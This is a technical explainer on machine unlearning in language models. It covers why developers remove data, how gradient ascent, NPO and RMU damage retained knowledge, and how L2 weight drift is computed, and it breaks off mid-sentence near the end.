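# Why machine unlearning can damage a model, and what L2 weight drift shows about the damage

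## What unlearning is and what counts as damage

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen a chosen part of its training data, called the forget set. The rest of the training data is the retain set. Most recent work concerns large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Unlearning often makes such a model worse at things that nobody wanted it to forget, and in bad cases the model can no longer finish a sentence. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows a model that, after only two passes over the forget set, begins an answer sensibly and ends it with "running running running". Models in the paper also produced gibberish on general-knowledge questions.

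### Why developers remove data

Privacy law is one motive for unlearning. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges organisations to erase a person's data without undue delay when certain grounds apply. It is less clear what this means for a model that has already learned from the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) advised that authorities may order a developer to erase unlawfully processed training data. The order may extend to the whole dataset or the model itself if erasing part of the dataset is impossible and the measure is proportionate. In India, the Delhi High Court held in May 2026 that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. The lawyers quoted in *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) doubt that a trained model can fully comply.

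Copyright is another reason for unlearning. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that song lyrics memorised in the parameters of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o count as unauthorised copies, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports that OpenAI has appealed. The company maintains that its models learn statistical relationships and store no copies. A Munich court has since found six songs memorised in the models of the music generator Suno, according to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*.

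Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons or how to break into computers. They already train models to refuse requests for it, but *ConceptGuard* (2026) notes that attackers can get around refusals, whereas unlearning aims to remove the capability itself. The paper adds that current unlearning methods may only hide the capability.

### The retrained model as the ideal

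The sure way to remove data from a model is to retrain without it, and *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning by comparison with this. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R = D \setminus F$ the retain set. Training involves randomness, so training on $R$ gives a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if it gives the same distribution, and approximate if the two distributions are within a stated tolerance of each other. The definition doesn't specify whether to compare the models' weights or their behaviour.

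This ideal is impractical for a large language model. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that retraining takes too much computation, especially when requests keep arriving, and point out that the GDPR allows about 30 days for each. *LACUNA* (2026) makes using less computation than retraining a criterion of unlearning. Experimenters can avoid a full retraining. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models (trained them further) on facts about invented authors. Their reference is the same starting model fine-tuned only on the retain-set authors, which takes hours of computing, while a full retraining would take months.

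What counts as damage depends on which model the unlearned model is compared with. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics, which it must later unlearn. If a model retrained without those solutions could not do the harder problems, then the unlearned model should lose that skill too, and its lower mathematics score is a success. Strictly, damage is how far the unlearned model falls short of the retrained one. Where no retrained model exists, researchers compare with the original instead, which is reasonable only if the forget set contributed little to the skills being tested.

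### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable numbers called weights. Take a network that chooses between two next words, A and B. A prompt enters as two numbers, $x = (1, 2)$, and the first layer computes two weighted sums:

$$h_1 = 2x_1 + 0x_2 = 2, \qquad h_2 = -1x_1 + 1x_2 = 1.$$

The pair $(2, 1)$ is the prompt's hidden representation. The second layer turns it into a score for each word. Its weights are 1 and 0 for word A and 0 and 1 for word B, so A scores 2 and B scores 1. The softmax function converts these scores into output probabilities, which are $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 0.73$ for A and 0.27 for B. Real language models have billions of weights, many layers with a nonlinear step between them, and thousands of numbers in each hidden representation, but the chain from weights to hidden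 representations to probabilities is the same.

Suppose this prompt belongs to the forget set and A is the answer to remove. Raising the weight $-1$ to $0$ removes it by changing the hidden representation to $(2, 2)$, so the network gives each word a probability of 0.5. But that weight also affects other prompts. For a retain-set prompt $(2, 3)$, the change lowers the probability of A, the right answer, from 0.95 to 0.73.

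KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) puts a number on such a shift. For original probabilities $P$ and new probabilities $Q$ over the possible next tokens $y$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

KL divergence measures how much more probable the original model makes a token than the new model does, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over tokens drawn from the original model. It is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities. Swapping the models can change its value. For the forget-set prompt, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is 0.11 and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is 0.12. For the retain-set prompt, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is 0.17, so by this measure the edit changed the model's predictions more on the prompt it was meant to leave alone than on the prompt it targeted.

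### The usual objective

To prevent that kind of side effect, most methods train on both sets at once. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) gives the common form as a trade-off between two losses, where a loss is a number that training tries to lower:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Here $\theta$ is all the model's weights. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. Gradient ascent raises the model's prediction error on that set, negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same with a gradient that shrinks as unlearning proceeds, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's hidden representations of the text. The retain loss is usually the ordinary prediction error on retain-set text or the KL divergence from the original model's predictions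 on that text. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss matters.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the retain loss in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They made the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B unlearn a single forget set, in tests that used scientific abstracts and computer code. At the highest of the three learning rates (training step sizes) they tried for this test, gradient ascent alone cut accuracy from 78.9% to 60.3% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 50.9% on the retain set. When they added ordinary training on retain-set text, retain-set accuracy fell only to 63.5%. Forget-set accuracy also fell less, to 68.5%, so the added training prevented nearly half of the forgetting.

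The retain loss also protects only what its data cover. Developers often cannot use the full retain set because of storage, privacy or access limits, so *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) replaces it with a mixture of text related to the forget set and general text from Wikipedia. The loss then does not directly protect anything the model learned from other sources.

### Utility and the tests for it

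Utility is how well a model retains the knowledge and abilities that unlearning was not meant to remove. No single test measures it, and the three best-known benchmarks assess it quite differently.

TOFU tests whether a model can forget some of 200 invented authors and still answer questions about the other invented authors, real authors and world facts. MUSE tests whether a model can forget news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Its six criteria include no verbatim recall, no trace that the text was in the training data, and preserved utility. WMDP tests whether accuracy falls on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Yoon and colleagues object that WMDP doesn't identify training documents to delete. It therefore has no retrained model for comparison, and they think it measures suppression of a capability rather than unlearning.

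Even the word "utility" means different things in different benchmarks. In MUSE, it is the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on retain-set questions, which for the Harry Potter task come from a fan encyclopedia about the books. In TOFU, it is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three for each of the three groups of questions outside the forget set. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that averaging would not hide one very low score. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary mean of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. A TOFU utility near zero may therefore mean that the model scores near zero on all nine measures or on only one.

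The measured damage also depends on which knowledge is tested. When Maini and colleagues used gradient ascent plus a retain loss to make Llama-2-7B unlearn 5% of their invented authors, its answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, its answers about real authors less so, and its answers about world facts hardly at all. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) found the same side effect close to the forget set in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Three methods lowered a word-overlap score by 21.7 to 26.8 percentage points on the forget set and by 11.3 to 24.3 on the retain set, from starting values of about 43 on each.

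### Four meanings of "collapse"

Authors describe severe damage as collapse, but they use the word for different events, and one of them need not be damage at all.

Damage often means that test accuracy falls to nearly zero, but brief further training can restore almost all of the lost accuracy. Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive unlearning requests on Yi-6B. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, accuracy ended at 9.1% on the forget set and 6.2% on the retain set. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$, both ended at zero. After brief further training on the forget sets, the first model returned to 80.0% and 65.0%, about where it had started, while the second reached only 2.1% and 1.8%.

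Xu and colleagues trace the difference to extreme representation drift, a large change in the hidden representations of the same inputs, which they call representational collapse. In recoverable models the hidden representations stayed close to the originals; in the others they moved far away across many layers. One of their measures is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Feed the same $N$ inputs to the model before and after unlearning, and record one layer's hidden representations as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Subtract the average row from each matrix. Then compute, for every pair of inputs, the dot product of their two rows, which gives an $N \times N$ table of similarities for each model. With $H = I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ doing the subtraction, the tables are $K_X = HXX^\top H$ and $K_Y = HYY^\top H$, and

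$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X^2)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}.$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treating each table as a long list of numbers. A score of 1 means that the inputs still resemble each other in the same proportions as before, and a score near 0 means that the old pattern of resemblance is gone. Because CKA compares only these patterns, it stays at exactly 1 if unlearning applies the same rotation to every hidden representation, even though the later layers, whose weights were trained on the old orientation, may then produce nonsense.

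Rank loss is a different kind of damage, in which the hidden representations come to vary along fewer directions than before. In the two-word network, the pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ for all prompts would fall on a single line. The two numbers would then carry only one number's worth of information, and no later layer could restore the rest. Drift does not imply rank loss, since a rotation moves every representation without losing a direction. CKA can also stay high despite rank loss. If the variance of the hidden representations is ten times as large along one direction as along another, erasing the weaker direction completely still leaves a CKA of 0.995.

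"Model collapse" is the established term for what happens when developers repeatedly train a generative model on its own output: its answers become less varied until, in the limit, they don't vary at all. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) cause this deliberately. They train a model on its own answers to forget-set questions, for example by selecting those that least resemble its original answers, and combine this with ordinary training on the retain set. They specify that "collapse" refers to the output distribution, not to utility.

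### What a distance between weights might tell

Testing for damage is slow, and there is no clear point at which to stop. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that a complete test of retention would have to cover every fact unconnected to the forget target. CKA and KL divergence don't need an answer key, but they also compare models only on the inputs that someone chose to run.

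L2 drift is the straight-line distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning. Anyone who has both sets of weights can compute it in a single pass over the files, without running the model on any inputs. In the two-word network, one weight moved by 1, so the L2 drift is 1, and the model's predictions on the retain-set prompt got worse. Adding about 0.71 to each of the two output weights that multiply $h_1$ also gives a drift of 1, but both words' scores then rise by the same amount on any given prompt, so no probability changes.

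Two updates can therefore move the weights the same distance while one does real harm and the other does none, so L2 drift cannot measure damage in general. But unlearning methods do not pick their updates at random, and these updates may be similar enough that damage rises with distance. If so, L2 drift might reveal damage that would otherwise take many tests to find.

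## Theory: why forgetting updates grow and spread

Most forgetting updates raise the model's loss on the forget set, step by step, by changing weights that the model also uses for retain-set text. The shape of the forget loss affects how far the weights move, and the overlap between forget-set and retain-set text affects how much the update changes the model's performance on material it was meant to keep.

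### Gradient ascent has no stopping point

Language models learn by lowering cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Write $z_j$ for the model's score for token $j$ (its logit), $p_j$ for the probability that softmax computes from the scores, and $y$ for the correct token. The loss on that token is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

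It is 0.7 when the token has probability one half, 6.9 at one in a thousand and 13.8 at one in a million, and it has no upper limit. Its derivatives with respect to the scores are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq y).$$

Ordinary training subtracts a small multiple $\eta$ of these derivatives from the scores. As $p_y$ approaches 1, the derivatives approach zero, and so do the updates. Gradient ascent adds the same multiple instead, so the score of the correct token changes by $-\eta(1-p_y)$. This step is small while the correct token still has a high probability, and its size approaches $\eta$ as that probability approaches zero.

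In the two-word network of the previous section, word A starts one point ahead of word B. Each ascent step changes that lead by $-2\eta(1-p_A)$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the first step lowers the lead by 0.27. Once A's probability has fallen to 1%, each further step lowers the lead by at least 0.99 and raises the loss by about 1, so the loss grows without limit.

The weights behave the same way. Word A's score is the dot product of its output weights $w_A$ with the hidden representation $h$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $w_A$ is $(p_A - 1)h$. Late in unlearning, $p_A$ is close to 0, so if $h$ stays the same, each step shifts $w_A$ by almost exactly $-\eta h$. These steps have nearly the same size and direction, so L2 drift grows in proportion to the number of steps.

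Ascent also concentrates the probability it takes from the correct token. Each alternative's score rises by $\eta p_j$, so an alternative with probability 0.2 gains twice as much as one with probability 0.1. The gap between them widens with each step, until a single token has nearly all the probability. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined the first answer token that unlearned models predicted for questions about hazardous biology. After gradient ascent or NPO, a few tokens had very high scores, and these were often rare or irrelevant to the question. A model in this state can easily repeat one word over and over, as the TOFU model did with "running".

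### NPO slows the growth but does not end it

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed a forget loss whose push fades. They started from preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and kept only the worse one. For a forget-set answer with probability $p$ under the current model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ under the original, the NPO loss is

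$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

Training lowers this loss, and it cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of $\log p$, which is what gradient ascent follows, multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $p = p_{\text{ref}}$ and $W = 1$, so the first step of NPO is a step of gradient ascent. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and each token of a 50-token answer has become $e$ (about 2.7) times less likely. Since $p$ is the probability of the whole answer, it has fallen by a factor of $e^{50}$. Then $(p/p_{\text{ref}})^{\beta} = e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$ and $W$ is about 0.013, while the weight in gradient ascent would still be 1.

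We can roughly estimate the fading's effect over time by assuming that a step at full weight lowers the answer's log probability by 1 and that nothing else about the gradient changes.

| Answer's probability relative to the original | NPO weight ($\beta = 0.1$) | Steps, gradient ascent | Steps, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $e^{-10}$ | 0.54 | 10 | about 14 |
| $e^{-50}$ | 0.013 | 50 | about 760 |
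| $e^{-100}$ | 0.00009 | 100 | about 110,000 |

The fade is slow at first. An answer whose probability has already fallen by a factor of about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) still receives more than half of the original push. A smaller $\beta$ delays the fade, and Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO's gradient converges to that of gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

They also proved the difference in growth for a simple model, logistic regression, which predicts one of two labels from a weighted sum of the inputs. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ forget-set inputs, $\theta_0$ the starting weights and $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ steps of size $\eta$. There are constants for which

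$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\|_{X^\top X} \;\text{ lies between }\; \frac{C_1\,\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \;\text{ and }\; \frac{C_2\,\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{for gradient ascent,}$$

while for NPO the same distance grows like $\sqrt{n}\,\log(1 + C\eta t/n)$. The theorem requires at least as many weights as forget-set examples, inputs and starting weights of limited size, and inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another. For NPO, the step size must also be at most 1.

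The distance in the theorem is the length of $X(\theta_t - \theta_0)$, which is the total change in the model's scores on the forget set. Unlike plain L2 drift, it doesn't count weight changes that have no effect on those scores. In logistic regression, both distances grow at the same rate if the forget-set inputs are nearly perpendicular and of similar length, because every step moves the weights along those inputs. In a deep network, they may grow at different rates because the hidden representations change during unlearning.

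The paper's language-model experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues ran them on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023. They measured forget quality, the p-value of a test of whether the unlearned and retrained models behave alike on the forget set, and counted values above 0.05 as success. When they removed 1% of TOFU's authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply, with or without a retain loss. When they removed 5%, only the NPO variants exceeded 0.05. With a suitably weighted retain loss, NPO exceeded 0.05 even when they removed 90%, and utility stayed above 0.55.

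NPO did less well in later tests. Gu and colleagues compared versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, that had unlearned hazardous biology. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 58.5%, the NPO version 43.7%, and a version trained with a variant of gradient ascent 45.7%. On a set of open questions about world knowledge, the original answered 1,591 correctly and the NPO version 53.

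The theorem does not rule this out, because logarithmic growth also has no ceiling and the theorem covers only the speed of the movement, not how much it harms the model's performance on retain-set text. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so can partly offset a gradual shrinking of the gradients.

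### Growth inside the feed-forward layers

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, alternates between attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) studied what gradient ascent does to the feed-forward layers.

Their main theorem concerns a plain feed-forward network under pure gradient ascent. If the loss rises without limit, the scores must also grow without limit, because cross-entropy is large only when a wrong answer's score is far above the right answer's. The scores are $z = W_L a$, where $W_L$ is the last layer's weight matrix and $a$ is the vector of its input activations. Since $\|z\| \le \|W_L\|\,\|a\|$, the last layer's weights must grow without limit if the activations stay bounded. If the activations are unbounded,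 the last layer's gradient becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, because it is proportional to $\|a\|$ and the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores does not shrink toward zero.

A second theorem extends this growth to the gradients of earlier layers. It assumes that the error signal travelling back through the network never reaches zero. The proof needs a slightly stronger assumption, because a signal that stays above zero could still shrink fast enough to cancel the growth of the last layer.

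Real unlearning runs last a limited number of steps and usually include a retain loss, so the growth may not matter in practice. Garg and colleagues tested this case by using gradient difference (gradient ascent plus a retain loss) to make the model Phi-1.5B unlearn 10% of the TOFU authors. They trained only LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which leave an original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learn a change $AB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices. Despite the retain loss, norms in the feed-forward layers rose to 280 times their initial values over 1,000 steps, and gradients reached about $10^5$. The attention layers grew much less.

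The tested remedy passes the learned change through a bounded function, applied to each entry separately, so that the layer uses $W_0 + \sin(\omega AB^\top)$ or $W_0 + \tanh(AB^\top)$. No weight can then move by more than 1, however long the ascent continues. With the sine, gradients stayed between about 10 and 100.

| Adapter (Phi-1.5B, 10% of TOFU authors) | Forget quality | Utility (original: 0.52) |
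|---|---|---|
| ordinary LoRA | $1.5 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.28 |
| tanh | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| sine | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 0.94 looks like a lucky run, since five runs with different random seeds averaged 0.72, but that average is still far above 0.05. The tanh row is the cleaner test of the theory because the sine also lets the adapter make higher-rank changes, which could help for reasons unrelated to growth. With ReLU, which has no upper limit, utility fell to 0.02.

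One method in the same comparison used ordinary adapters and did about as well, with a forget quality of 0.79 and a utility of 0.52. Its forget loss has a finite optimum, which the model reaches when it predicts every token with equal probability. Limiting the weights and limiting the loss had similar effects, which fits the view that a loss with no finite optimum makes the updates grow.

Limited growth does not guarantee small drift, though, or that the model keeps the knowledge it should retain. If each weight changes by at most 1, the L2 drift in a single 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, the size of a feed-forward matrix in Llama-2-7B, can still reach about 6,700. When Garg and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn the news articles in MUSE, the sine adapter lowered the score for knowledge of the retain set from 55.2 to 42.1. Ordinary LoRA kept that score at 50.9, but the model then reproduced the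 forget-set articles more faithfully than before unlearning. A stable update can therefore still damage retained knowledge, and the cause must lie in the update's direction as well as its size.

### Shared gradient directions carry the damage

The two-word network shows how the damage travels. Keep its first layer fixed. Only the difference between the two words' output weights then matters, which leaves two weights, $v = (1, -1)$. Word A's lead over word B is $v \cdot h$. The forget-set prompt has the hidden representation $h_f = (2, 1)$ and a lead of 1. The retain-set prompt has $h_r = (4, 1)$ and a lead of 3. A is the right answer to both, so each has the loss $\log(1 + e^{-v \cdot h})$, whose gradient is $-(1 - p_A)\,h$:

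$$g_f = -0.269\,(2, 1) = (-0.54, -0.27), \qquad g_r = -0.047\,(4, 1) = (-0.19, -0.05).$$

For any small change $\Delta v$ in the weights, the retain loss changes by approximately $g_r \cdot \Delta v$. A step of gradient ascent is $\Delta v = \eta g_f$, and therefore

$$\text{change in retain loss} \approx \eta\; g_r \cdot g_f = 0.115\,\eta.$$

The dot product is positive, so forgetting the first prompt harms the second. With $\eta = 0.1$, the forget loss rises by 0.038 and the retain loss by 0.013, close to the predicted 0.011.

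The same step doesn't change the scores for a prompt with the hidden representation $(1, -2)$, because that vector is perpendicular to the forget-set prompt's representation. For a prompt at $(1, 3)$ with the right answer B, the dot product of the two prompts' gradients is negative, so the step improves the prediction. How much an update harms the model's predictions on a piece of text therefore depends on the direction of that text's gradient.

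*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for networks in general. The rule also works in reverse, so a step of ordinary training on retain-set text lowers the forget loss when the dot product is positive. That may be why the retain loss prevented nearly half of the forgetting in the Yi-6B test described earlier.

Chen and colleagues then asked when a cleverly chosen step could avoid the harm. Suppose that a step may have length at most $R$ and must raise the forget loss by at least $Q$. To first order, every permitted step raises the retain loss if and only if

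$$g_r \cdot g_f \;>\; \|g_r\| \sqrt{\|g_f\|^2 - Q^2/R^2}.$$

The angle $\theta$ between the two gradients determines how much forgetting is possible without harm. If $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, the best harmless step moves along the part of $g_f$ that is perpendicular to $g_r$. It achieves a fraction $\sin\theta$ of the forgetting that an unrestricted step of the same length could. In the two-weight example, the angle is 12.5 degrees and the fraction is 22%. A developer who wants more forgetting from a step of that length has to accept some harm to the retain-set prompt. When the two gradients point in the same direction, no harmless forgetting is possible.

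*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a related result for parts of an update. It splits the change to a weight matrix into perpendicular components, its singular directions. Along any component where the forget and retain objectives conflict significantly, a sufficiently small step that improves one must worsen the other. *GRU* (2025) states that the retain loss does not get worse if the gradient that the update descends has a positive dot product with the retain gradient. Several methods use this by removing the harmful directions from the update.

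Experiments support the link between similarity and damage. Chen and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and had it unlearn images from one class. They then replaced a growing share of the forget set with images from the rest of the data, making it more like the retain set. The dot product rose with the share of replaced images (a correlation of 0.99). At 75% replacement, gradient ascent made the classifier worse on both the forget and retain sets. With Llama-2-7B, the average dot product was about 50% higher when the retain set contained paraphrases of forget-set text.

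The dot product also rose during unlearning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early steps use up the directions that improve both objectives. If so, the same amount of forgetting reduces retained ability more late in a run than early on, and damage would grow faster than the number of steps.

All of this uses a straight-line approximation, which fails for large steps. In the two-weight example with $\eta = 0.5$, the approximation predicts that the retain loss will rise by 0.057, but it rises by 0.106. The gap is due to the curvature of the loss, which the dot product leaves out.

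### Common words in the forget set

Almost any forget set has some overlap, because private or hazardous text consists largely of ordinary words. In "The author was born in Lisbon", only the last word reveals private information, yet gradient ascent lowers the probability of all six. The model predicts words like "was" with confidence, so their push of $1 - p$ is weak at first and strengthens as their probability falls.

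In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) used NPO to remove 5% of the TOFU authors, and utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. When they applied NPO only to the words that ChatGPT had marked as carrying the unwanted information, utility fell less, but still by 74%.

The second result is more surprising, because the model's loss on the common words rose even though the forget loss no longer included them. When Zhou and colleagues added ordinary training on the common words of the forget set, that loss stayed low and utility declined much more slowly. Their experiment therefore shows two causes of the damage. The first is direct suppression of common words, which a better choice of target words removes. The second is that suppressing the unwanted words also suppresses their neighbours. This effect remains, presumably because all the words of an answer share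 the same weights and much of the same context.

Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the remaining damage to the softmax function. A model can make a token less likely by lowering its score or by raising the scores of other tokens, and either change lowers the forget loss. In their tests, the output probabilities moved far from the original model's on both the retain and forget sets. They replaced NPO's probability with the token's own score, so that raising other scores no longer counted as forgetting. This made both shifts smaller. With this change and the training on common words, the model kept 70% of its utility after forgetting 10% of the authors.

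On the longer texts of MUSE, Zhou and colleagues found that gradient ascent and NPO both reduced knowledge of the retain set to zero when used without a retain loss. With a retain loss, NPO kept 42.4 of the original 54.6 points on the news task, but only 10.6 of 69.4 on the books task.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) formalizes this idea by defining a token's retain conflict as the minimum damage that fully suppressing the token would do to performance on the retain set. The theory assumes that tokens specific to the forget set have little or no conflict, while structural tokens, such as function words, have a lot. Computing the conflict exactly would require a complete optimization for every token, so this separation remains an assumption. Zhou and colleagues' experiments make it plausible for function words. They also give some reason to doubt that the unwanted words are free of conflict,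 since utility fell when NPO targeted those words alone.

### RMU changes hidden representations on purpose

RMU avoids the open-ended loss altogether. It sets a target for the hidden representations at one layer of the network. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the representation of token $t$ in the model being trained, $h_0(t)$ the representation of the same token in the original model, $u$ a fixed random direction of length 1, and $c$ a positive number. Averaged over tokens, the loss is

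$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\|^2.$$

The first part pulls every token of the forget set towards the same point, $cu$. The second keeps retain-set tokens where they were, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Gu and colleagues trained a variant of RMU with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$, changing weights in layers 5 to 7 to steer the representations at layer 7.

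This is deliberate representation drift, and if the first part of the loss reached zero, it would also be complete rank loss on the forget set. Every word of a text about anthrax would have the same hidden representation at the chosen layer, so the layers above could not distinguish the words. The model would have to continue the text without information about its content. Gu and colleagues give an example of what can happen. Asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, the RMU model generated a made-up description of the drug, while the NPO model repeated strange tokens.

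The push of the forget term is proportional to the distance between $h_\theta(t)$ and $cu$, so it fades as the representation approaches its target. RMU should therefore not cause the runaway growth that gradient ascent does. It can still spread to other text, for much the same reason. Suppose that a layer computes $h = Wx$ and that training shifts the representation of a forget-set input $x_f$ by some vector $\delta$. The change to $W$ with the least L2 drift that achieves this also shifts the representation of every other input $x$, by

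$$\delta \; \frac{x_f \cdot x}{\|x_f\|^2}.$$

In the two-word network, the forget-set prompt is $(1, 2)$ and the retain-set prompt is $(2, 3)$, so the fraction is $8/5$. Without the retain term, the retain-set prompt would move 1.6 times as far as the prompt RMU targeted. Like any retain loss, the retain term counteracts this only for text that resembles the retain data.

Broad exams show hardly any such harm. In the comparison by Gu and colleagues, RMU lowered the MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.5%, and the number of correct answers about world knowledge barely changed (1,597 against 1,591). But few questions on a broad exam cover topics close to biological weapons, so an average over all subjects can hide a loss on those topics.

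*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tests for losses of this kind. A language model wrote its 352,961 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles, using up to 1,000 articles related to each of 584 topics from the biology part of WMDP. The questions vary in their distance from the hazardous topics, where distance is how dissimilar two articles are according to a model that compares texts. For example, the bacterium that causes anthrax is close to the 2001 anthrax attacks, and a data leak at the genetics company 23andMe is a little further away.

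All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct, including RMU, lowered accuracy most on topics close to the target. For most methods, accuracy recovered on more distant topics, but after gradient difference it stayed low throughout. RMU's pattern was nearly identical in Zephyr-7B, which suggests that the pattern depends more on the method than on the model. Some of the loss on the nearest topics may be appropriate, but how much is unclear without a retrained model for comparison.

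Rinberg and colleagues also measured accuracy at eight successive checkpoints for two of the methods. With ELM, which trains the model to respond as if it lacked the knowledge, accuracy dropped early and then partly recovered. With RMU, it fell steadily. A forget loss with a finite target can therefore keep damaging the model for as long as training continues, even without the runaway growth of gradient ascent.

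## Theory: how weight distance is calculated and when it raises the loss

L2 drift summarizes an update to billions of weights in one number. Researchers calculate that number in several ways. The same drift can raise the loss a lot or hardly at all, depending on the direction of the update.

### The formulas

Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta_u$ for the weights after unlearning, each as a list of $N$ numbers, and $\Delta = \theta_u - \theta_0$ for the update. The global L2 drift and the relative L2 drift are

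$$\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|\theta_0\|}.$$

A network's weights are grouped into matrices. The drift of one matrix $W_\ell$ is $\|\Delta W_\ell\|_F$, the L2 norm of its change when the matrix is treated as one long list of numbers (the $F$ stands for Frobenius). Its relative drift is $\|\Delta W_\ell\|_F / \|W_\ell\|_F$. The squared drifts of all the matrices add up to the squared global drift. Relative drifts don't add up this way, so their average over layers usually differs from the global relative drift.

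The two-word network has first-layer weights 2, 0, −1 and 1 and output weights 1, 0, 0 and 1, so $\|\theta_0\| = \sqrt{8} = 2.83$. Raising one first-layer weight by 1 gives a global relative drift of 0.35. The relative drift is 0.41 in the first layer and 0 in the second, so the average across layers is 0.20. A paper could correctly report either 0.35 or 0.20 for the same edit.

For a LoRA adapter, the change is the product of its two narrow matrices, multiplied by a scaling factor:

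$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling number. The drift is $\frac{\alpha}{r}\|BA\|_F$. With $\alpha = 32$ and $r = 8$, leaving out the factor $\frac{\alpha}{r}$ would understate the drift fourfold. The separate sizes of $A$ and $B$ don't measure drift, because training usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, so $A$ has a positive size before the model has changed. Computing the drift doesn't require building the full matrix $BA$, since $\|BA\|_F^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(B^\top B\,AA^\top)$ uses only $r \times r$ matrices.

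### Larger models drift further

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, used gradient ascent to make two Llama-3.2 models unlearn TOFU authors. Averaged over forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, the L2 drift was 0.875 in the smaller model and 1.363 in the larger. The smaller has about 1.24 billion weights, so the root-mean-square change per weight is

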